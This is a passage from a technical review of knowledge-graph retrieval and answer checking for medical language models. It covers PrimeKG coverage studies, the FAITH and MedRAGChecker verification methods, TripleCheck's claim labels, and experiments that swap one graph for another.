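The MedQA result could mean that GPT-5.2 had already learned the facts in PrimeKG, or that MedQA questions seldom require them. MedQA mostly tests diagnosis and treatment decisions, while most of PrimeKG records where proteins occur in the body or which drugs interact. Knowing all of those relationships may not be enough to choose the right treatment.

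An earlier test suggests that strong models haven't learned everything in public graphs. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, GPT-4o, now an old model, gained almost 12 points from UMLS facts. It could hardly have gained that much if it had already learned them.

Two papers from November 2026, by one team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, give further reasons for doubt. In LABEL, Rayeed and colleagues measured how often ordinary text mentions what PrimeKG records about 574 drugs. Wikipedia articles mentioned 20.3% of the sampled indications but only 9.8% of the contraindications, and PubMed abstracts showed a similar gap.

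Famous drugs have longer articles, so the team compared each drug's uses with its own contraindications and pooled the results as an odds ratio:

```
OR = Σ (I⁺ × C⁻ / N) / Σ (I⁻ × C⁺ / N)
```

For each drug, I⁺ and I⁻ are the numbers of indications that the text names and omits, C⁺ and C⁻ are the same for contraindications, and N is the total. If an article named two of a drug's three indications and one of its three contraindications, the ratio for that drug alone would be (2 × 2) / (1 × 1), or 4. A ratio of 1 means no imbalance. The ratio was 2.19 for Wikipedia and PubMed combined and 1.05 for full FDA labels.

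The team then tested whether models had the same gap, using 600 indications and 600 contraindications as questions with five options, so guessing would give 20%. As Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications. PrimeKG's contraindications therefore contain information that models of this size lack.

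Rayeed and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of written safety facts, but their results suggest this is only part of the explanation. Even when the fact appeared in Wikipedia, the 14-billion-parameter model got only 40.0% of contraindications right, compared with 84.2% of indications. Articles usually open with what a drug treats and put its warnings in a long list, which may make the warnings harder to learn. Some PrimeKG contraindications are also only mild cautions, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean a model missed an important danger.

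Retrieved text helped when it contained the answer. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a passage that named the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. Replacing passages from Wikipedia and PubMed with passages from FDA labels raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8% for the 135 questions whose label named the condition, but lowered it by 4.9 points for the other 211. Over all 346 questions, the gain works out to about three points. A system that sends safety questions to drug labels therefore needs to check that the label mentions the patient's condition.

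The other paper, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, examines passages that are true but too general. For example, a passage may say that lovastatin treats hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats), while PrimeKG lists familial hyperlipidaemia, an inherited form. It found that, for the same 574 drugs, Wikipedia and the PubMed abstracts together omitted the exact disease for 77.5% of 3,444 PrimeKG facts.

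They also report that 66.4% of 1,800 facts were missing both from the drug's Wikipedia article and from the memory of a small model. This is almost no evidence that a graph would add facts GPT-5.2 lacks, because the small model was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which did little better than guessing. Wikipedia omitted the disease for 88.6% of the facts, and guessing among five options would miss four-fifths of those, or about 71% of the total.

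The experiments with retrieved passages are more useful. Rayeed and colleagues gave each model a question whose options were five similar diseases and "not enough information". They compared passages that named the exact disease, only a broader family of diseases, or neither.

| Model | Declined, family named | Declined, neither named | Correct when answering, family named | Correct when answering, disease named |
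|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.3% | 83.8% | 59.4% | 95.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 18.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 83.7% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 75.0% | 53.3% | 90.6% |

The models declined much less often when the passage named the family, and roughly half of the answers they then gave were wrong. Some of this difference arose because the questions were harder to begin with. After the team subtracted each model's results without a passage, naming the family still lowered the rate of declining by 13.8 points. The team also edited 130 passages that named the disease, changing only that detail by either naming the family instead or deleting the sentence. Models declined 17.4 points less often when the passage named the family than when the sentence was deleted.

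Grounding a model in a relevant passage can encourage it to guess. A passage that said moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, without specifying the type, led all five models in the study to choose a specific bacterial pneumonia. Telling the models to decline when a passage named only a broad category made them decline more often on every kind of passage, including those that contained the answer.

A disease classification could supply the missing detail, but only if the software starts from the right family. When it did, the list of that family's members contained the correct disease 98.5% of the time and typically had 14 entries. When Qwen2.5 7B had to pick the family from the passage, the list contained the correct disease only 30.0% of the time. Even with the correct family, choosing its most-studied disease worked better (46.8%) than asking the model to choose (35.9%).

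Many of these errors would do no harm. A patient who asks what lovastatin is for can use the answer "high blood fats", because the inherited form is only one reason to take it. The missing detail matters more when a warning applies to only one subtype, or when two subtypes need different drugs.

Together, LABEL and CLADE show that small models and ordinary text lack many of PrimeKG's facts, but neither paper tested a leading model. A better test of redundancy would be to ask GPT-5.2 or a newer model about a random sample of PrimeKG's contraindications, with and without the graph, and have pharmacists check the answer key. So far, the claim that public graph facts are redundant has good support for exam questions but very little for drug warnings.

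### Combining a graph with a patient's record

Public facts may also help when a question combines them with private data. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs*, linked hospital records to PrimeKG. In 29.9% of 28,582 intensive-care stays, laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Many of those drugs may still have been the right choice, because PrimeKG doesn't distinguish cautions from prohibitions.

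The team wrote 3,200 questions that each required both a finding from the record and a fact about a drug. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a system ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then calculated how much the two sources added in combination:

```
interaction = AUROC(both) − AUROC(record only)
              − AUROC(graph only) + AUROC(neither)
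```

Either source alone did only slightly better than chance. The interaction was +0.194, so the two sources together helped much more than their separate effects would predict. In a related test with five candidates, the system ranked the correct one first 57.5% of the time. When the team removed or scrambled the relevant graph facts, this fell to between 18.5% and 29.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

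The test favours PrimeKG because the correct answers depend on PrimeKG's own relations. But when Du and colleagues used the records to predict patients' outcomes, adding PrimeKG facts as general background gave no consistent benefit. Facts loosely related to the question didn't help on MedQA either. A graph seems most likely to help when the question depends on one particular relation and the software finds it.

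### A purpose-built graph for childhood influenza

Developers can also build a graph for a narrow subject that general models know poorly. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph covering ready-made traditional Chinese medicines given to children with flu. The team used a language model to extract facts from 142 publications and checked its output by hand. The graph has 3,211 nodes and 19,671 relationships, with links to the passages that support them.

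The system chooses from a set of prewritten Cypher queries, which avoids the errors models make when they write their own. The model must then answer only from the query results and flag when the evidence is insufficient. Three specialists compared DeepSeek-Flash's answers to 80 questions with and without the graph, not knowing which version had produced each answer.

The specialists could judge 78 pairs of answers. Of the answers written without the graph, 11 (14.1%) contained at least one unsupported factual statement, while none of those written with it did. With the graph, average accuracy rose from 2.02 to 3.05 out of 5, and completeness from 2.42 to 3.11. Counting answers with unsupported statements measures hallucination more directly than most studies do, and better than multiple-choice accuracy does.

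An accuracy of 3.05 is still mediocre. A system can avoid unsupported statements by saying that it lacks evidence, which is safer than inventing a dose but doesn't answer the question. Zero in 78 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The design gave the graph a considerable advantage. Li and colleagues wrote the questions from the publications used to build the graph, and 20 of the 80 asked about the source of the evidence, which a model without those publications was unlikely to know. They also didn't test the model with ordinary text retrieval, or with the instruction to admit uncertainty but without the graph. Either approach might have removed many of the unsupported statements.

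"Supported" here means that the publications contain the claim, not that the medicine works. The team found that the guidelines they used scored relatively poorly for rigour of development, and a graph built from weak evidence will contain weak claims even if it reproduces its sources accurately.

### What happens when the graph contains errors

All these gains depend on the graph being reasonably accurate. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how much error in the graph a system can tolerate. Its benchmark, OKGQA, has 850 general questions that need a paragraph-long answer, such as why Richard Nixon resigned. The facts come from DBpedia, so the results apply only indirectly to medicine.

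They scored each answer by the share of its claims that outside evidence supported. FActScore checks the claims against Wikipedia, and SAFE uses Google searches. These are the results for GPT-4o before the team introduced any errors:

| Evidence in the prompt | FActScore | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate triples | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Paths | 75.6% | 90.2% |
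| A connected part of the graph | 75.3% | 90.8% |

The graph helped GPT-4o, but Wikipedia passages alone provided about 14 of the 20 points it gained on FActScore. The graph, DBpedia, also comes from Wikipedia, so its facts were especially likely to pass FActScore's check against Wikipedia. SAFE has no such link to DBpedia, and there the best graph method beat the passages by only 3.4 points.

For a second version, OKGQA-P, Sui and colleagues damaged the graph in four ways: deleting edges, attaching edges to the wrong nodes, swapping relations between edges, and replacing relations with similar but incorrect ones. Systems that retrieved separate triples or paths lost their advantage when about half of the edges were damaged, and then did worse than a model that reasoned step by step without a graph. With the similar but incorrect relations, the graph still helped as long as fewer than 40%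 of edges were damaged. Retrieving a connected part of the graph was the most robust method, perhaps because the correct edges around a false one gave the model some context.

Nearly a third of SemRep's triples were wrong in testing, so by that standard even a graph extracted from PubMed might help on average. But an average score can hide a dangerous error. If an error changed the relation between ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis from "contraindication" to "indication", the model could recommend a drug that worsens the patient's muscle weakness, yet one false claim among thousands would barely change the score. Real errors also differ from random damage because extraction software may repeat the same mistake across many papers, which would make the false fact look well supported.

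### Tests on newer models

Graph experiments lag well behind the models people now use. The newest model that Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested was GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Newer models have probably learned more public facts, so a public graph would add less, but their training data still can't include a hospital's private rules or warnings issued after training.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on 150 questions about drugs, genes and the brain. The models answered either from memory or by writing queries to the graphs. On questions that needed several hops, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose from 80% from memory to 88% with queries, whereas the MedQA scores were flat. The most likely reason for the difference is that the researchers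 took the correct answers to their questions from the graphs themselves.

Their measure of hallucination also favours the graph. It counts an answer as a hallucination if any claim in it is missing from the graph, so a true statement that the graph lacks would count against the model. Some of the reported scores also can't be exact results from a single run. GPT-5.1 scored 95% on the 50 single-hop questions, but 47 correct answers would give 94% and 48 would give 96%. The researchers may have averaged several runs or rounded the results. An eight-point gain on 70 multi-hop questions is only five or six more correct answers, too few to show that the strongest models generally benefit.

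## Checking finished answers against a graph

Checking an answer after the model has written it can catch false statements that retrieval did not prevent. The hardest part is deciding what to conclude when the graph has only an indirect path for a claim, or nothing at all.

### How FAITH scores an answer

FAITH, the checking system that Zhou and colleagues built, works in four steps. First, GPT-4o breaks the answer into atomic claims written as triples. It lists the medical entities and then the relations between them, guided by five examples that clinicians wrote. It goes over the answer several times to find claims it missed, and a further prompt instructs it to review its own list critically.

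Next, the software matches each entity to a concept in UMLS, which also serves as the graph. UMLS has 3.4 million concepts and more than 23 million relationships. FAITH sets aside any claim with an entity it can't match.

The third step finds the shortest path between the claim's two entities. Searching every path in a graph this large would take far too long, and the shortest path is usually the most direct evidence.

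Finally, FAITH scores the claim t against the path p:

```
W(p, t) = S(p, t) / [ Σ e^(α × PR(eᵢ)) / u(rᵢ₋₁, r̂)  +  1 / u(rₖ₋₁, r̂) ]

S(p, t) = average of cos(rᵢ, r̂) over the k − 1 relations in the path
```

The sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1, so it covers only the entities between the two ends of the path.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r̂ | The relation in the claim, such as "treats" |
| eᵢ, rᵢ | The i-th entity and i-th relation in the path |
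| k | The number of entities in the path |
| cos(rᵢ, r̂) | How similar in meaning two relations are, from the cosine similarity of their vectors |
| S(p, t) | The average similarity between the path's relations and the claim's relation |
| PR(eᵢ) | PageRank, a measure of how central a node is in the graph |
| α | A scaling constant, set to 100 |
| u(rᵢ, r̂) | How closely the two types of relation go together in the graph (higher means closer) |

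To see how this works, take three paths that all have a relation similarity of 0.9, with every u equal to 1:

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edge | 0.9 / 1 | 0.90 |
| Two hops through a specific node (PageRank 0.0001) | 0.9 / (e^0.01 + 1) | 0.45 |
| Two hops through a generic node (PageRank 0.01) | 0.9 / (e^1 + 1) | 0.24 |

The extra hop halves the score, and going through a generic node nearly halves it again. A generic node such as "pain" connects to so many drugs and diseases that sharing it proves very little. Sharing a specific node, such as a particular enzyme, is better evidence of a real connection.

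The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores. It can range from −1 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues interpret a negative score as a contradiction. If nine claims score 0.9 and one scores −0.5, the answer still gets 0.76. But FAITH keeps each claim's score, so a developer can also look at the lowest one.

Only the similarity term can make the score negative, because everything else in the formula is positive. This is a weakness because people use words with opposite meanings in similar sentences, so language software often gives them similar vectors. "Indication" and "contraindication" are a likely example. If their vectors are close, the claim that a drug treats a disease could score well even when the graph's only edge between the drug and the disease is a warning not to use it.

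### Clinicians' ratings and damaged graphs

Zhou and colleagues compared FAITH's scores with the judgments of 20 UK clinicians, each with at least five years of experience. The clinicians used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate answers to 16 medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official answer key. Each clinician rated five answers, and at least two clinicians rated each answer.

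FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the clinicians' ratings, the highest of any method tested. The correlation for BLEU-4, which counts the sequences of words an answer shares with a reference answer, was only 0.081. FAITH's result is more impressive because the method doesn't use a reference answer, and patients' questions don't come with one.

However, the study had only 16 questions with three answers each, which gives at most 48 answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. Part of the correlation may also come from differences between the three sources. The clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama's lowest, so a method that only detected each source's style would also have correlated with their ratings.

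The clinicians also marked the most incorrect claim in each answer they had rated below 5 for factuality. FAITH identified these claims with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59 (an F1 score of 0.62), so it missed about four in ten of them. In 83.6% of the answers, the marked claim was among the five that FAITH scored lowest. That would help someone reviewing a long answer, but not one with only six or seven claims.

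Nearly half of the worst claims that FAITH found in GPT-4o's answers concerned the signs and symptoms of diseases. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the model, but the method may also contribute, because symptoms are harder than drugs to match to standard terms.

Rewording answers had little effect on FAITH's scores. When GPT-4o paraphrased each answer ten times, the scores typically varied by 1.4% of their average. But GPT-4o had instructions to keep the medical terms, so the test doesn't show what happens when an answer uses a patient's words instead of a doctor's.

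FAITH also did fairly well outside question answering. Its scores for 345 language-model summaries of clinical trials correlated with experts' judgments at 0.61. It also tended to score true claims higher than false ones in two collections of 750 and 300 health claims.

Zhou and colleagues then damaged UMLS in three ways to see how much FAITH depends on the quality of its graph. They deleted 20% of the edges at random, deleted 20% of the nodes, or added 20% more edges that were false. Deleting nodes and adding false edges both made FAITH noticeably worse.

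Missing nodes and false edges did the most harm, probably because the software looks for the shortest path between entities. If an edge is missing, it can often find a slightly longer path, but if a node is missing, it can't check any claim about that drug or disease. A false edge is worse still, because a single one between a drug and a disease can replace a longer, more accurate path as the evidence.

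### Refusing or retrieving when the score is low

A low score can also trigger an action before the user sees the answer. Zhou and colleagues tested two actions on the lowest-scoring 5% to 50% of GPT-4o's answers to MedQA questions: refusing to answer, and retrieving facts from the graph and having the model try again.

Refusing answers based on the graph check raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than refusing those the model seemed least sure about. This suggests that the graph adds information that the model's own uncertainty doesn't contain. Retrieval also improved accuracy, and it takes less computation when the system uses it only for doubtful answers.

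Both options also raised the answers' FAITH scores, but this is much weaker evidence. Removing the lowest-scoring answers is bound to raise the average score, and facts retrieved from a graph will tend to agree with that graph whether or not they are correct.

At the 50% setting, the system would refuse to answer half of the questions, and someone with an urgent problem might get no advice. A health chatbot that refuses a question should therefore at least tell people where to get help. The refusal trigger also doesn't cover answers in which no claim matches the graph, because they have no scores to average. The developer has to decide how to handle these answers, and letting them through would exempt the ones that the graph is least able to check.

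### Adding a check against text

Some checkers use a graph together with ordinary text. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) checks answers from systems that retrieve passages from medical literature. It first tests whether the passages support each claim, contradict it or do neither (textual entailment). Three small medical models, trained on labels from GPT-4.1, do this in about 0.3 seconds per claim. They cost $0.0004 per claim, roughly a fiftieth of what GPT-4.1 costs.

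The text check produces a probability p that the passages support the claim. The graph check links the claim's subject and object to nodes and produces a plausibility score s from 0 to 1. The system combines the two only when the text strongly supports the claim and the graph score is low:

```
P = σ( β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s) )    if p > 0.7 and s < 0.3
P = p                                         otherwise
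```

Here logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which maps probabilities onto an unbounded scale, and σ converts the result back into a probability. The weight β sets how much the text affects the score. Ji and colleagues call this rule selective gating, and it changed the score of about 12.3% of the claims that had a match in the graph.

Ji and colleagues' main example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. This is false and dangerous, because aspirin can lead to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The retrieved passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, so the claim scored 0.93 on the text check. It scored 0.05 on the graph check. They report a combined score of 0.18, and the system rejected the claim.

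The example doesn't fit the recommended settings. Its combined score of 0.18 requires a β of about 0.26, but the recommended value is 0.7. That value would give a score of 0.72, above the threshold of 0.5, so the system would accept the claim. Rescaling the graph scores first, which is also recommended, could change the result if it made 0.05 much smaller. A developer should test the aspirin claim before relying on the default settings.

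The rule also treats a low graph score as a conflict, when it may only mean that the graph lacks the fact. For example, suppose a trial published last month found a new use for an old drug. The retrieved paper clearly supports the claim. The graph contains both the drug and the disease, but no edge connects them because the graph is older than the trial. The system would lower the score of this true claim for the same reason it lowers the score of the false one about aspirin.

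Another problem is that Ji and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if their system labels it as contradicted. An invented claim that the passages neither support nor contradict is labeled "neutral" and doesn't count. The small models were also poor at finding contradictions. They agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of labels overall, but their F1 score for contradictions was only 41.3%.

GPT-4.1's labels may not be reliable for patients' questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 96.2% of claims from a set of research questions, but to only 32.1% of claims from questions that people posted on Reddit.

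Ji and colleagues also had two annotators review 86 claims on which the text check and the combined check gave different verdicts. They report that the annotators agreed with the combined check 69.8% of the time and with the text check 63.4% of the time. These figures can't both be right for such claims. When the two checks disagree, at most one can match the annotators, so the two rates can't add up to more than 100%, but these add up to 133%.

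The annotators also had to judge each claim only by the retrieved passages. When the passages leave out the danger, as in the aspirin case, an annotator could mark the claim as supported, and the graph's correction would then count as a mistake. The study therefore can't measure the main benefit that Ji and colleagues hope to get from a graph, which is catching medically false claims that the text supports.

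A breakdown by subject suggests that a graph is most useful for checking claims about drug side effects and treatments. When adding the graph changed a verdict, the change was correct for 72% of side-effect claims and 68% of treatment claims, but only 51% of claims linking genes to diseases. Adding the graph made verdicts worse for 23% of claims about lifestyle and general guidelines. The breakdown covers 199 claims, more than the annotators checked, so it isn't clear who decided which changes were correct. The pattern is still plausible, because biomedical graphs contain far more about drugs than about sleep or exercise.

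### Showing readers what has support

Instead of giving the answer a score, a checker can show its findings to the reader. González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, describe a system of this kind from the drug company Novo Nordisk. It leaves the answer unchanged and labels each claim according to whether the retrieved passages and the graph support it:

| Passages | Graph | What the label suggests |
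|---|---|---|
| Support | Support | The claim is well established and has a source |
| No support | Support | The claim may be true, but the answer lacks a source for it |
| Support | No support | The claim may be new, or the graph may be incomplete |
| No support | No support | The claim may be a hallucination |

The system adds a separate warning if either source contradicts the claim.

SciFact, a collection of scientific claims paired with abstracts, includes the claim that vitamin B12 deficiency raises levels of homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood. This is true, but SciFact labels it as unsupported because the abstract doesn't mention it. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted had support in the company's graph. A checker that used only the abstracts would have treated these the same way as invented claims.

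TripleCheck had an F1 score of 0.70 on SciFact. González and colleagues call this competitive, but two of the four other systems they compared it with under similar conditions scored higher, at 0.74 and 0.79. Readers can also learn little about the graph from this score because, to fit SciFact's labels, González and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the abstract supported it, not if the graph alone did.

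Only one expert, a biomedical researcher, gave feedback on the labels, after reviewing 30 claims. The researcher liked being able to accept some parts of an answer and question others, but wanted a simpler display with details available on request. One person's opinion can't show whether the labels help people make better decisions, and González and colleagues plan a larger study to find out.

The researcher also tended to see the graph as the more objective source. That is risky because software extracted this graph from papers, patents and clinical trials, and a label such as "supported by the graph" could make a reader trust a claim that came from an extraction error. González and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations made people trust an AI system more even when it was wrong.

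### A screen for harmful answers

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper on models with poisoned training data, Alber and colleagues tested a graph as a screen for harmful answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the screen had a recall of 91.9%, an F1 score of 85.7% and a precision of 81.3%, but the recall and F1 score imply a precision of about 80.3%.

The screen missed about one in 12 harmful answers, and about one in five of its alarms was false. This is a strong result for an automatic check, but in ordinary use a larger share of its alarms would be false if harmful answers were rarer than in the test.

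### Missing facts and misleading paths

In all of these systems, a true claim may be missing from the graph. A system can treat a missing claim as false, which is called the closed-world assumption, or as unknown, which is called the open-world assumption. The closed-world assumption is reasonable for a complete list, such as the active ingredients on a drug's licence, but it is unsafe for side effects, because doctors continue to discover new ones after a drug goes on sale.

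A simple calculation shows how often a missing claim would be true. Let t be the share of a model's claims that are true and c the share of true claims that the graph contains. If the graph contains none of the false claims, then:

```
P(true | missing) = t(1 − c) / [ t(1 − c) + (1 − t) ]
```

If 90% of the model's claims are true and the graph contains 87% of the true ones, about 54% of the claims missing from the graph are true. If the graph contains only half of the true claims, the figure is 82%.

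As models improve, a claim's absence from the graph becomes weaker evidence of a hallucination. If 98% of a model's claims are true and the graph's coverage is still 87%, about 86% of the missing claims are true, and a checker that treated every missing claim as false would wrongly reject them.

Whether a claim has a match can also depend on when someone checks. Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, had ChatGPT list drugs, genes and symptoms linked to diseases, then checked whether each pair of terms appeared together in PubMed abstracts. Of the disease–drug pairs, 14.3% had no match in abstracts from 2009 to 2014, but only 9.5% of the same pairs had none in abstracts from 2020 to 2024. Hamed and colleagues sensibly describe a pair without a match as "yet to be verified" rather than false.

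Different wording can also make a fact seem to be missing from the graph. Even with synonyms included, only 61% of the symptoms that ChatGPT listed matched a standard vocabulary, compared with 91% of the drugs. ChatGPT often used everyday language, such as "sad mood" where the vocabulary has "depression". Chatbots that write for patients should use everyday language, but this may make their answers harder to check.

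A connection in the graph may not support the claim being checked. Hamed and colleagues count a pair of terms as verified if the two appear together often enough in abstracts, without checking what the abstracts say about them. A claim that a drug treats a disease would therefore pass even if those abstracts reported that the drug causes it.

Path scores reduce this problem but do not remove it. Feng and colleagues' cancer graph had a path from carteolol to haemangiomas, through a receptor and another drug, propranolol. Suppose FAITH checks a model's answer that carteolol treats haemangiomas and finds this three-hop path. If the first two relations each have a similarity of 0.4 to "treats", the last has a similarity of 1, every u is 1 and both intermediate nodes are specific, the claim scores about 0.20. The score is low but positive, even though none of the three edges records that carteolol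 treats anything.

MedRAGChecker can have the same trouble with a direct link. With one of its graphs, it scores a claim 0.9 if one entity appears anywhere in the other's listed properties, which include both indications and contraindications. As Ji and colleagues describe the method, the claim that a drug treats a disease could score 0.9 because the graph lists the disease as a reason not to take the drug. It may also match a claim to the wrong entities. When people checked 100 claims matched to MedRAGChecker's other graph, the subject was correct in 78% and the object in 76%.

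A checker for drug advice should confirm a claim only if the graph contains the same relation the claim states, and should treat an indirect path as a reason to look further. This would leave more claims unconfirmed, but that is safer than giving claims false support.

### What to do with unmatched claims

Developers need a policy for claims that the graph can't confirm or refute, and each option has a different safety cost:

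| Policy | If the claim is true | If the claim is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of the score | It has no effect on the score | The error has no effect on the score |
| Flag it for the reader | The reader may ignore good advice | The reader gets a warning |
| Search text for evidence | A good search can confirm it | It usually remains unconfirmed, but a misleading passage may support it |
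| Remove it from the answer | The answer may omit something important | The error disappears |

FAITH leaves unmatched claims out of its score, which is fair to a model that mentions a new drug but can also reward invention. If six of an answer's ten claims match the graph and score 0.8 each, the answer scores 0.8 even if the other four are about a drug that doesn't exist. Reporting the number of claims checked beside the score, as in "0.8 on six of ten claims", would show that some went unchecked. KGARevion's internal check goes further and keeps unmatched triples as evidence for its answer.

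Flagging is more honest, but it works only if readers pay attention to the flags. By the calculation above, most flags on a strong model's answers could be false alarms, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore every flag. A doctor can look up a flagged claim in a minute or two, but a patient may have no way to tell whether the claim is wrong or just too new to be in the graph.

If the graph has no triple matching a claim, TripleCheck searches for documents that mention both entities and tests whether they support the claim. MedRAGChecker also relies on text when it can't link a claim to the graph. Using text is probably the best policy for new drugs and recent warnings, because papers and official notices appear before anyone adds their contents to a graph. But it takes longer and reintroduces the errors of text checking. If MedRAGChecker had failed to link aspirin to the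 graph, for example, it would have accepted the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections.

The best policy also depends on how a patient would act on the claim. An unmatched reassurance, such as "you can safely take these two drugs together", can cause serious harm if it is wrong, so the system should remove it or send it to a pharmacist unless it finds good evidence for the claim. The system should normally keep an unmatched warning and flag it, because deleting a true warning could be just as harmful. The flag should include advice to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before stopping a prescribed drug.

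## What changes when one graph is replaced by another

When a graph lacks the facts needed to answer a health question, one remedy is to use a different graph. Lavrinovics and colleagues suggest this for MultiHal's medical questions and say their design "allows for easy substitute of the KG endpoint". They didn't test the swap, so nobody knows whether PrimeKG would have improved MultiHal's low scores on PubMed questions.

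Other teams have each run one system on several graphs. Their results show that a more relevant or more complete graph doesn't always lead to better answers, though none of these teams replaced Wikidata with PrimeKG.

### Three graphs on two diseases

*Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs in RAG-Enhanced Healthcare LLMs* (Anuyah, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) built three graphs from PubMed abstracts. One covers type 2 diabetes, another covers Alzheimer's disease, and a joint graph draws on papers that mention both. The subjects overlap because people with diabetes have a higher risk of dementia. The team ranked the abstracts by how well they matched lists of terms about causes, symptoms and biomarkers, and used the top 1,000. Language models then replaced pronouns and abbreviations with full names, split up long sentences and extracted triples. The team kept only causal relations and merged variant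 names by hand.

The test had 100 multiple-choice questions written from the joint graph and another 110 written from facts that appeared in similar form in both single-disease graphs. One question is about the two processes through which diabetes raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Seven models answered the questions with no graph, with each graph alone, and with two merged sets.

This table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with joint-graph questions before the slash and shared-fact questions after it. Each number is an average of three runs, and I calculated the bottom row.

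| Model | No graph | Diabetes | Alzheimer's | Joint | Diabetes + Alzheimer's | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 96 / 61 | 84 / 58 | 93 / 61 | 89 / 53 | 92 / 60 | 93 / 62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91 / 43 | 87 / 46 | 82 / 50 | 84 / 44 | 85 / 50 | 82 / 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 / 61 | 69 / 53 | 66 / 56 | 67 / 54 | 63 / 51 | 65 / 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 / 56 | 86 / 58 | 91 / 59 | 92 / 52 | 91 / 54 | 92 / 54 |
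| Mistral 7B | 67 / 38 | 67 / 36 | 73 / 44 | 72 / 35 | 68 / 40 | 69 / 39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 79 / 46 | 83 / 47 | 88 / 56 | 84 / 47 | 83 / 58 | 87 / 57 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91 / 65 | 85 / 56 | 89 / 64 | 87 / 51 | 90 / 56 | 89 / 55 |
| Average | 86 / 53 | 80 / 51 | 83 / 56 | 82 / 48 | 82 / 53 | 82 / 52 |

The joint graph contained the facts behind the joint-graph questions, yet five of the seven models did worse with it than with no graph. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83% to 67%. The models could probably answer most of the questions without the graph, and the extra facts interfered. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Thinking, which Anuyah and colleagues tested separately, got 99 and 98 of these questions right.

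On the shared-fact questions, which were harder, the Alzheimer's graph helped four models and raised the average by about three points. The joint graph lowered it by about five points.

Anuyah and colleagues conclude that a graph should match the scope of the questions. Their results only partly support this. The joint graph was the closest match for the joint-graph questions, but it did slightly worse on them than the Alzheimer's graph, which had the best average of any graph on both sets of questions. The Alzheimer's graph may have been better, or the questions may have focused more on that disease.

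The evidence against merging is more convincing. When the team added the diabetes graph to the Alzheimer's graph, five of the seven models did worse on the shared-fact questions, although both graphs contained those facts. Qwen2.5 fell from 64% to 56%.

All these differences call for some caution. The team's significance tests compare repeated runs on the same questions, so they can't show whether the results would hold for other questions. With only 100 questions, a score of 86% has a margin of error of about seven points. The answer key may also contain mistakes, because software extracted the facts behind it. On the shared-fact questions, Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 62.7%, which would be surprising if the questions were a sound test of medical knowledge.

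### The same checker on different graphs

Zhou and colleagues ran FAITH, which normally uses UMLS, with PrimeKG and with OGBL-biokg, a biomedical graph from a machine-learning benchmark collection. FAITH ranked five language models in the same order with each graph, but its performance changed. The stable ranking helps a developer choose between models, but it is less reassuring for a patient, because two graphs can produce the same ranking and still contain conflicting information about whether a particular drug is safe.

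FAITH was relatively easy to move to another graph because it matches both the entities in a claim and the nodes in the graph to UMLS identifiers. The developer can keep that matching step when the graph changes. MultiHal has no such step, since its linking tool returns Wikidata items.

Ji and colleagues tried MedRAGChecker with DRKG and with BioPortal, a collection of biomedical vocabularies and classifications. In the table, coverage is the share of claims the software could link to the graph, and agreement is how often the graph check and the text check produced the same result on those claims.

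| Source of the questions | Coverage, DRKG → BioPortal | Agreement, DRKG → BioPortal |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (research papers) | 45% → 95% | 43% → 38% |
| LiveQA (consumer questions) | 78% → 97% | 46% → 40% |
| MedQuAD (US government health websites) | 74% → 96% | 44% → 54% |
| MedRedQA (Reddit) | 66% → 93% | 41% → 36% |

For every 100 claims from PubMedQA, DRKG agreed with the text on about 19 and disagreed on 26, while BioPortal agreed on about 36 and disagreed on 59. Some of BioPortal's extra disagreements may be valuable, because a graph check is most useful when it contradicts a misleading passage, but others may be false alarms. Agreement rates alone can't distinguish the two, so someone with medical training would have to judge the claims.

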